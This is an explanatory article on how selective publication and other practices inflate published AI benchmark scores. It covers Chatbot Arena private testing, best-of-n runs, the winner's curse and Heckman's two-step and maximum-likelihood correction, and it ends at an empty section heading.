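# Correcting for selective publication when estimating AI model capability: Heckman's method, single crossing and multiple equilibria

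## What is being estimated, and why can published scores mislead?

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and publish some of the results. Buyers and governments use those results as evidence of what the models can do. The published results are sound evidence if the unpublished ones are similar. But a developer usually knows a score before deciding whether to publish it, and has an obvious reason to hold back poor scores. If it holds them back, the average published score will be too high.

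Econometricians call this sample selection. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sees repayment only on the loans it granted, where the loan officer decided partly on private impressions of the borrower that also bear on the risk of default. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction that models the selection and the outcome together. To work reliably, it needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, and a decision rule that responds to that variable in only one direction, a condition called monotonicity. Single crossing, a condition from economic models of signalling, concerns the result itself. As the result improves, the gain from publishing changes from negative to positive only once, so a developer publishes everything above some threshold. It is unclear whether AI developers meet these conditions, particularly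 if the same scores could be published under one set of expectations and kept private under another. There are few applications to AI. Howe fits Heckman's model to public benchmark tables in a short closing exercise, but going further requires relying on derivation and on methods built for other industries.

### Scores and capability

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a collection of queries plus a scoring function. A model's true score is the value of that function over the whole collection. A sample score, computed on the queries somebody ran, is an estimate of the true score. This definition needs two additions to address selective publication. First, the true score is the score a model would get under a fixed procedure (the same prompt, surrounding software and computing budget), averaged over repeated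 runs because models answer with some randomness. Second, a model has this score whether or not anyone publishes it.

A true score, in the sense used here, need not be meaningful. Models have true scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, even though OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

Capability is the underlying ability that true scores on many benchmarks reflect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the two with a curve borrowed from educational testing:

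score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The research group Epoch AI builds an index on this curve. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, they should score 25% and 72%.

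Inverting the curve gives capability from a score: C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. If a published score is 55% but should be 50%, the capability estimate is 2.5 points too high on the shallow benchmark and 1.0 too high on the steep one. If the published score is 95% but should be 90%, the estimate is 9.3 points too high on the shallow benchmark and 3.6 on the steep one. A modest bias in published scores can therefore cause a large bias in estimated capability, especially for strong models on easy tests.

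Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the single number is a simplification. In their data, Claude models scored above the curve's prediction on a coding benchmark and below it on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that two factors, roughly general strength and a lean towards some domains over others, account for more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability, raises the more basic objection that it is not obvious what it means for a problem to be intrinsically difficult for an AI system, or whether difficulty exists apart from a given benchmark. The curve is good enough for the problem at hand, but the developer can see in the results where a model departs from it, such as a particular weakness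 in maths or vision, while an outsider cannot.

### Three gates

A result passes three gates before the public sees it, and each one removes a different population.

The release gate comes first. Developers train many versions of a model and release few of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that developers run benchmarks repeatedly during development to compare versions and pick the one to ship. The gate removes the unreleased models and all their scores. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know about models in use, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what the laboratories can build.

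At the evaluation gate, the pairs of model and benchmark that drop out are the ones nobody ran. Each has a true score, but no one knows it, often because testing costs money.

The last gate is publication, where the developer has a result and decides whether to publish it. Withheld results are missing from the published scores. Only this decision can depend directly on how good the score is.

A blank cell in a table of published scores can mean that the model was never tested on that benchmark or that the result was withheld, and outsiders can't tell which. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 4,493 of 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. After they dropped sparsely covered models and benchmarks, the share rose to 23.3%. In Every Eval Ever, a community store of results, Helm and colleagues count 15% of model-benchmark pairs as evaluated, and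 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

Some blanks have an innocent public explanation. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and gave reasons that concerned the benchmark. Most blanks have no public explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) treats a missing score as a reflection of the state of disclosure and not as evidence that the capability is missing. This is a sensible default for a funding body, but it goes too far as a rule of inference, because if developers do withhold bad results, a blank is some evidence of a bad result. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the missing scores were withheld and how many were never measured, which the table does not show. Howe's exercise has the same limitation because its selection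 variable records only whether a paper reported a score, so it merges the evaluation gate with the publication gate.

Correcting for the publication gate alone recovers the true scores of released models on the benchmarks their developers ran. Correcting for the earlier gates as well requires further assumptions about why developers release some models and skip some tests.

### Inflated scores with nothing hidden

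Published scores can be too high even when no cell is blank, for example when a developer runs a test several times and publishes the best run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times per configuration, changing nothing between runs. One configuration, built on Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Publishing the best run would overstate the true score by 2.5 points. This is close to what chance predicts, since the largest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here was 1.4 points. Across all twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one configuration's lead of 0.054 over another came from a single unlucky baseline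 score and disappeared when the test was repeated.

Training towards the benchmark, by contrast, raises the true score itself. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded equivalents of test items. Accuracy on the same benchmark's remaining items rose by up to 22 points, or 10 to 11 points when the share of such items in the training data was realistic, and most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks. Exposure to test items can also be unintentional. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. By November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) had reported test sets in the training data of base models,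 the raw models that developers go on to refine. In all these cases, the model really achieves the score but is less capable than the curve implies.

Scores also depend on the test setup. Agents rely on a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If a developer picks the scaffold that gives the highest score, the published score is accurate, but for a setup that nobody else used.

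Heckman's method corrects only for missing scores, and it assumes that each published score is an unbiased measure of the true one. If a developer publishes the best of ten runs on every benchmark, every benchmark has a published score and the method has nothing to correct. If training has inflated the true scores, even a perfect correction recovers the inflated scores.

### Three kinds of missing data

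Whether missing results do any harm depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Data are missing completely at random when every value has the same chance of going missing, as when a server's rate limit cuts off some test runs. They are missing at random, a misleading name, when the chance depends only on what the analyst observes. They are missing not at random when the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything observed.

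The table shows six invented models. All six have a published coding score, and four also have a published maths score. The last three columns give the maths scores the public sees in each case.

| Model | Coding score | True maths score | Completely at random | At random, given coding | Not at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 65 | – | 65 | 65 |
| C | 80 | 55 | 55 | 55 | – |
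| D | 60 | 55 | 55 | – | 55 |
| E | 60 | 45 | – | 45 | 45 |
| F | 60 | 35 | 35 | – | – |
| Plain average | | 55 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Average reweighted by coding score | | 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |

When scores go missing completely at random, the plain average is right apart from chance error, which the example avoids by using a convenient draw. In the next column, all three strong coders publish but only one of the three weak coders, model E, does. The plain average is then too high, but counting model E three times, to stand for all the weak coders, brings it back to 55. In the last column, each developer withholds its maths score if it is poor for a model with that coding score. The public sees the same four scores as before, 75, 65, 55 and 45, but reweighting leaves the average at 60 because two of the three models in each group publish.

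The problem in the last column is also hard to detect. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* points out that an analyst can refute "completely at random" by finding observed traits that predict which values are missing, but cannot tell "at random" from "not at random" using the observed data. Here, that check would show that coding scores predict missingness in the harmless middle case but not in the harmful last case.

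*What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) makes the same point with medical records. Young, healthy patients often have no blood pressure on file, and age and medical history may explain the gap well enough. They are less likely to explain missing body mass index, because a doctor can see that a patient is overweight and records the figure for that reason, so the recorded values run high even among otherwise similar patients. Developers can select results even more precisely than the doctor, because they know the exact score when they decide whether to publish it.

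### Why reweighting fails

Econometricians call the problem in the last column selection on unobservables. Publication depends on something that the analyst cannot see and that also affects the score. The unseen factor might be a gap in the training data that the developer knows about, or the score itself.

A little algebra shows why observed traits cannot fix it. Let y be the true score, x the observed traits, s = 1 if the developer publishes, and p(x) the publication probability given x. Reweighting divides each published score by p(x). Averaged over all results, this gives

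E[ s × y / p(x) ] = E[ E(y | x, s = 1) ]

The right-hand side is the average published score at each x, averaged over all values of x. It equals the average true score if published and withheld results have the same mean at each x. Under selection on unobservables, these means differ. Reweighting corrects the mix of models but doesn't remove the bias among models with the same x.

Reweighting can even make matters worse. Howe simulated data in which a hidden factor, correlated at 0.9 with the noise in the outcome, helped decide which outcomes the analyst saw. Where outcomes were rarely observed, prediction intervals built to cover 90% of them covered 64.4%. Reweighting by the exact selection probabilities, which no real analyst would have, reduced coverage to 43.1%. With the correlation set to zero, the ordinary methods did well. Reweighting did harm because it gave more weight to the few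 cases that were observed despite a low probability of selection. Similarly, if developers seldom publish maths scores for small models, a small model with a published score may well have done surprisingly well, and reweighting would use it to represent all the others.

Collecting more data in the same way will not remove the bias. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used AI conversations in which users had rated every response, and sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. The bias in estimated satisfaction persisted as the sample grew, and the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value far less than 95% of the time. This happened even though the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample was small, with a magnitude of 0.029 when 5% of responses were sampled.

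### What readers make of a blank

So far we have treated the developer's publication rule as fixed, but in practice it also depends on how readers will interpret a missing score. An equilibrium is a set of publication rules and reader beliefs in which no developer gains by deviating and the beliefs are correct. For example, when drivers expect one another to keep right, each does best by keeping right, which makes the expectation correct. Everyone keeping left would also be an equilibrium, for the same reason.

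Publication may work the same way. A developer with a middling score is better off publishing it if readers assume that a missing score is very bad, but can withhold it if missing scores are common and readers don't treat them as a bad sign. The published tables differ between the two cases even though the models and their true scores are the same.

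## How selective are developers in what they publish?

Private testing on a public leaderboard is the clearest documented case of developers seeing their results before choosing which to publish. Developers also report scores on very different sets of benchmarks, but this could happen without anyone hiding a bad score. Two checks of the scores found no significant bias, though both could have missed a moderate one.

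### What developers announce

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 prominent developers mentioned in their launch announcements in 2025. The announcements covered 139 model releases, 112 of which came with at least one benchmark, and named 231 benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most popular benchmark, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of releases, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%.

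A buyer comparing two models will therefore often find few scores in common. But these figures reveal little about whether developers hide bad results. Suppose each of the 11 developers had an 8% chance of announcing any given benchmark, and chose by lottery without looking at the scores. The share of announced benchmarks with only one user would then be

11 × 0.08 × 0.92¹⁰ / (1 − 0.92¹¹) = 64%

which is almost exactly what Baack and colleagues found. Real choices cluster more than a lottery would, because developers share a core of favourites, but the headline figure is no sign of concealment.

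The variety has ordinary explanations. Of the benchmarks in the data, 28.1% came out during 2025, so they did not exist when developers launched the year's earlier models. Some tests suit only some models. MMMU, which includes questions about images, ranks second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones, perhaps because fewer of the Chinese models handle images. Developers also write their own tests, and OpenAI highlighted ten that it created.

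Marketing also plays a part. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of releases presented it as one, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published literature contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the report. So developers do not choose benchmarks purely for their quality, but the data cannot show whether they drop the ones on which they score badly.

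The study covers press releases and company blogs but leaves out system cards, the longer technical documents that developers publish alongside a model. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that announcements reflect the full set of internal tests, and they are surely right, but a score missing from an announcement may still have been published in the system card.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

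Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and put only their preferred variant on the public leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the study traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models, so the practice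 was common.

The bias this causes depends on why the chosen variant scored highest. If it is better than the others and the developer releases it, its high score is accurate, and the choice is part of the release gate. To the extent that the variant was lucky with its voters, its score is too high and misleads buyers.

A simple model separates the two. Let the variants' true scores have standard deviation t, let the voting noise have standard deviation e, and let both follow normal distributions. On average, the best of n variants scores

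c × √(t² + e²)

points above the typical variant, where c depends only on n and is about 1.5 for 10 variants and 2.0 for 27. Of that gain, a share e² / (t² + e²) is luck. The confidence intervals in Singh and colleagues' own tests imply noise of about 11 points. If 27 variants were equally good, the winner's score would be about 22 points too high. If their true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would score about 46 points above the average variant, but only 11 of those points would be luck.

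Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger but inconsistent figures. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary of findings, but a gain of about 50 from testing 20 in their main text. By the formula above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points among the variants' scores and the second implies 27. In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. The criticism is fair, because the simulation shows that picking the best variant raises the score, but the size of the increase depends on the assumed spread.

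The researchers also ran tests on the live site by submitting models from Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and employs several of them. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Noise accounts for all of the 17-point difference between the identical copies, but the 38-point difference probably also reflects a difference in quality.

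Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, but this does not answer the objection, because a developer who lists the better of two scores benefits from this noise. Arena's stronger argument is that voting continues after release, so new votes dilute the lucky ones. If a model had 3,000 votes when its developer chose it and then receives 3,000 more, the bias halves. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 51.6%. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants.

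Private testing can also raise scores by giving developers more of the site's prompts to train on. When the Cohere team went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. If it does, the gain comes from training towards the benchmark and not from selection.

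Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has labelled a model's score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive if the developer first tested the model anonymously. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Developers can no longer withdraw a model once it is public, because Arena will then finish the test and release the score. The policy does not include the ban on retracting any score or the fixed cap on variants, such as three at a time, that Singh and colleagues had asked for.

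Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 also differed from the model it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to please human voters. The organisers then added the public version to the leaderboard. For early releases, Arena now requires written confirmation that the listed and released models are identical.

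### Benchmarks that developers do and do not report

If developers favour benchmarks on which their models do well, the models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers report than on the ones they don't. Ho and colleagues tested this with 19 benchmarks created in 2024 or later. Nine had a publicly reported score from at least one of eight leading developers, and the other ten had none. The researchers fitted their capability curve to each group separately. They included one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups to put the two fits on the same scale, and repeated the analysis with different anchors.

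Estimated capability was on average 0.12 units higher on the reported group of benchmarks. On the paper's scale, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into two random groups, 100 times for each anchor. The p-value, the share of random splits with a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

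With so few benchmarks, though, the test could detect only a fairly large gap. If the gaps from random splits follow a normal distribution, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies that only a gap of at least roughly 0.19 units (if the test was two-sided) or 0.26 units (if it was one-sided) would have been significant, which is equivalent to four to six months of progress at the frontier.

The test is an even weaker check on selective publication because it counts a benchmark as reported if any of the eight developers reported it even once. Suppose one developer publishes a good score on a benchmark and another withholds a bad one. The benchmark goes into the reported group for both. If Epoch AI has measured the bad score itself, or found it on an outside leaderboard, that score is also in the data and lowers the estimate.

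The fitted curve also hides some inflation. If training towards a benchmark raises every model's performance on it equally, the fit will lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave the capability estimates unchanged. An anchor does not prevent this, because it fixes the difficulty of only one benchmark. The test can therefore detect only boosts that some models get and others do not.

Even a significant gap would have been ambiguous, because developers could widen it either by training towards popular benchmarks or by reporting only the benchmarks on which their models did well. Developers also sometimes have reason to withhold strong results, which would narrow the gap. The small gap is mild evidence against a large bias in developers' choice of benchmarks, but it is little help in judging whether a particular developer withheld a particular score.

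### Whether published scores are accurate

Epoch AI asked more narrowly whether an outsider who reruns a test gets the score the developer published. It compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results, using one model from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
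| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant, but Epoch AI's standard errors run from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a difference would have to be at least about 4 to 6 points to be significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher. Mistral had not reported a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Across the other seven models, the published scores are on average 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. This is consistent with no inflation, and also with the one or two points that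 a developer could gain by publishing the best of several runs.

The comparison gives some support to the assumption in Heckman's method that published scores accurately measure true ones. It cannot detect withholding, because a developer that reported its good scores honestly and left out the rest would still pass. GPQA Diamond is also a poor benchmark for finding missing scores, because it was the second most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements and readers would notice its absence.

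Outsiders can check few other scores in this way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which brings together public results from many sources, found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party, leaving about 900 pairs with a second source. It also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one detail needed to rerun the test, and that developers' own reports had the widest gaps.

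### The error from picking winners

Even if developers published everything accurately, the top score on a leaderboard would tend to be too high, because the leader has usually had some luck with the tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models on each. They measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the average excess down because the samples had fewer tasks than the full benchmark.

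Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven. To check the method, the researchers ranked the models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. An error of 0.9 points matters because leads on this benchmark are just as small. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models.

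No scores are missing here, so Heckman's correction does not apply. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the luck in the top score, so a longer benchmark reduces the error, but it would not correct for withheld scores.

### Changes in system cards during 2026

A developer that ran a benchmark for one model can usually run it for the next. So when a benchmark is missing from the newer model's published results, the developer probably chose to drop it, although the reason may be unrelated to the score.

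When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it gave a reason that others could examine. It had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's decision also covered future models, whose scores did not yet exist and so could not have influenced it. OpenAI may have had expectations about those scores, but the tests were faulty regardless.

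Anthropic has published some results that a developer reporting only favorable ones would have left out. It revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the model's single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%, because better checks had found three more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. According to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Anthropic also reported a decline in the next model's ability to find several items in a long text.

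Anthropic may soon stop reporting one test of that skill, MRCR. gentic.news quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the company kept MRCR in the card "for scientific honesty" but was slowly phasing it out because it is expensive to run and a poor guide to practical performance. Both reasons are plausible, but the absence of MRCR from later cards would not confirm them, because the decline that Opus 4.7 had just shown could also explain the omission.

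## How does Heckman's correction work?

Heckman's correction estimates how much selective publication has raised published scores on average, by comparing results that had different chances of publication. It cannot explain why a developer left out a particular score. Economists developed the method in the 1970s to study wages, which surveys record only for people who have jobs.

### Wages that nobody records

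People take a job if the pay is worth more to them than their time at home. Surveys therefore miss many of the lower offers, which makes the average recorded wage higher than the average offer. Gronau pointed out in *Wage Comparisons* (1973) that this hardly matters for American men aged 25 to 55, over 95% of whom were in the labour force, but does for married women, whose participation rate almost never exceeded 55%.

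Gronau sorted 26,530 married women from the 1960 census by race, age, education, number of young children and the family's other income. His key assumption was that other income affected whether a woman worked but not what employers would offer her. Women who differed only in that income would then face the same offers on average but work at different rates, so he could estimate the effect of selection from how recorded wages changed with the rate of working. For white women under 30 with a high-school education and no young children, the average recorded wage was $1.45 an hour, but the estimated median offer was $1.14. After adjustment for age and education, non-white women's recorded wages were 65% of white women's, while their estimated offers were 85% of white women's. Gronau warned that the assumptions were very strong and the estimates no more than an exercise.

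Heckman (1974), in *Shadow Prices, Market Wages, and Labor Supply*, modeled the decision to work, the hours and the wage together, and also estimated the wages that non-working women would have faced. He introduced a simpler two-step method in 1976. His best-known article, *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), showed that analysts could correct the bias by adding the right variable to an ordinary regression.

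In the AI case, a model's true score takes the place of the wage offer, and the developer's decision to publish takes the place of the decision to work. Like a wage offer that a woman turned down, a withheld score exists, but outsiders have no record of it.

### The two equations

With y, x and s standing for the true score, the observed traits and publication as before, the model is

Outcome equation: y = β′x + ε

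Selection equation: s = 1 if γ′w + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

The list x contains traits such as the model's size and the benchmark, and β contains their weights. The error ε is the difference between the score and what those traits predict. The list w contains the observed traits that affect publication, γ contains their weights, and u is everything else that affects the decision. Normally w includes everything in x plus an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of publication without affecting the true score. In Gronau's study, the instrument was the family's other income.

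Heckman assumed that ε and u are jointly normal with mean zero. The standard deviation of ε is σ. Only the sign of γ′w + u matters, so the scale of u is arbitrary, and its standard deviation is 1 by convention.

The correlation between the two errors, ρ, measures selection on unobservables. If a hidden weakness in maths lowers ε and also lowers u, by making the developer less willing to publish, ρ is positive. If ρ is zero, the unobserved factors that drive publication are uncorrelated with how good the result is. A negative ρ would mean that developers tend to hold back results that beat expectations.

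### The average published score

Let a = γ′w. A developer publishes when u > −a, which happens with probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

If two errors are jointly normal, one of them is a multiple of the other plus independent noise:

ε = ρσu + v

The noise v has a mean of zero and no connection to publication, so its average among published results is still zero. Any bias must come from u. Only values of u above −a lead to publication, and their average is

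E[u | u > −a] = (1 / Φ(a)) × ∫ u φ(u) du = φ(a) / Φ(a)

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs from −a to infinity. It equals φ(a) because the slope of φ(u) is −u φ(u). The ratio φ(a) / Φ(a) is the inverse Mills ratio, λ(a). Multiplying it by ρσ gives the average error among published results, so

E[y | published] = β′x + ρσ λ(a)

The first term is the average true score of all results with traits x, and the second is the bias. The inverse Mills ratio falls as publication becomes more likely, from about 1.75 when developers publish 10% of results to 0.80 when they publish half and 0.03 when they publish 99%. Multiplying it by ρσ gives the bias in score points. If ρ is zero, there is no bias, however few results developers publish. For a given positive ρ, the bias grows with σ, because developers have more variation to choose from.

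This formula is why Heckman described selection bias as a specification error. A regression that uses only published scores leaves out λ(a), so the estimates for the other variables are wrong to the extent that they pick up its effect.

### An example with two groups

Suppose two groups of results have the same true mean of 60, with σ = 8 and ρ = 0.6, so that ρσ = 4.8. Developers publish 40% of the results in group A and 80% in group B, and the rates differ for a reason unrelated to the scores.

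| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run | 250 | 125 |
| Results published | 100 | 100 |
| Publication rate | 40% | 80% |
| Inverse Mills ratio | 0.966 | 0.350 |
| Average published score | 64.64 | 61.68 |
| Average withheld score (not visible to outsiders) | 56.91 | 53.28 |

The published averages come from the formula: 60 + 4.8 × 0.966 = 64.64 and 60 + 4.8 × 0.350 = 61.68. An analyst sees these averages and the publication rates but does not know the true mean, μ, or the product ρσ. That leaves two equations with two unknowns:

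64.64 = μ + 0.966 ρσ

61.68 = μ + 0.350 ρσ

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2.96 = 0.616 ρσ, so ρσ = 4.8. Substituting this into the equation for group B gives μ = 61.68 − 0.350 × 4.8 = 60.

The spread of the published scores separates ρ from σ. Selection narrows the spread, because the published results are more alike than the full set. In group A the published scores have a standard deviation of 6.94 instead of 8. The formula for undoing this is

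σ² = (variance of published scores) + (ρσ)² × λ(λ + a)

For group A, a is −0.253, so the formula gives σ² = 48.1 + 23.0 × 0.688 = 64. This means σ = 8 and ρ = 4.8 / 8 = 0.6.

The solution assumes that the groups have the same true mean and differ only in their publication rates. With group A alone, we could not tell whether the true mean was 60 with selective publication or 64.64 with none. A second group with the same publication rate would not help, because it would give the same equation.

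### The two-step estimator

Real data have more than two groups, and publication depends on several traits at once. The two-step estimator handles this by running two regressions.

The first regression is a probit, which models yes-or-no outcomes. It uses every result, published or not, to estimate the weights γ that best predict which ones developers published. The analyst then uses these weights to calculate an inverse Mills ratio for each published result.

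The second step is an ordinary regression of the published scores on x and the estimated ratio. The coefficient on the ratio estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β without the selection bias. If the coefficient on the ratio is indistinguishable from zero, there is no clear sign of selection on unobservables, although such selection could easily go undetected in a small sample. In the two-group example, the regression draws a line through two points. The line rises by 4.8 score points for each unit of the ratio and equals 60 when the ratio is zero, which corresponds to developers publishing everything.

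The standard errors that ordinary software prints for the second regression are wrong, partly because the published scores are more tightly bunched where selection is stronger, and partly because the software treats the estimated ratios as known. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, give the corrected formula for the variance of the estimates:

V = σ² (X′X)⁻¹ [X′(I − ρ²D)X + Q] (X′X)⁻¹

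X is the table of explanatory variables for the published results, including the ratio, and I is the identity matrix. D has λ(λ + a) for each published result on its diagonal and adjusts for the uneven spread. Q adds the uncertainty from the probit. Analysts can also resample the data many times, repeat both steps on each sample and measure how much the estimates vary.

With the 200 published results in the example, the corrected estimate of the true mean has a standard error of 1.2 points if the analyst knows the publication rates exactly, and 1.3 if the analyst has to estimate them from the 375 evaluations. The plain average of the published scores has a standard error of only 0.5, but it is 3.2 points too high, so the correction is worth making. With a twentieth of the data, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 5.8 points, and the plain average would usually be closer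 to the truth.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates both equations together. It searches for the values of β, γ, σ and ρ under which the observed data would be most probable. As Heckman (2021), in slides on *Shadow Prices, Market Wages and Labor Supply*, explains, the likelihood in the 1974 paper covers the entire sample of married women, including those without jobs. For AI evaluations, each withheld result contributes

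log Φ(−a)

which is the log of the probability that a developer withholds a result with those traits. Each published result contributes

log [φ(e) / σ] + log Φ( (a + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²) ), where e = (y − β′x) / σ

The first part is the density of the score, and the second is the log of the probability that a developer would publish a result with that score. In group A, this probability is 14% for a score of 52, 38% for a score of 60 and 67% for a score of 68. It would rise more steeply with the score if ρ were larger.

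If the normality assumption is right, maximum likelihood uses the data more fully than the two-step method. Toomet and Henningsen note that in 1976 Heckman put the cost of one maximum likelihood run at $700, against $15 for the two-step method. Cost is no longer the obstacle, but the search for the maximum can stop at the wrong estimates. When Toomet and Henningsen refitted a textbook model of married women's wages from poorly chosen starting values, the search stalled with ρ at almost exactly 1. A more robust search found a solution with a higher likelihood than the one in the textbook.

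A more worrying failure for AI evaluations occurs when a developer publishes every score above a fixed cut-off and withholds the rest. Publication then depends only on the score, so ρ equals 1. Toomet and Henningsen simulated 1,000 observations under a rule of this kind. Maximum likelihood estimated ρ at just under 1 but could not produce standard errors, while the two-step method estimated it at 1.15, which is impossible for a correlation. A simpler model, the tobit, handles a strict cut-off directly, but the analyst has to know that developers decide this way.

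### What an instrument adds

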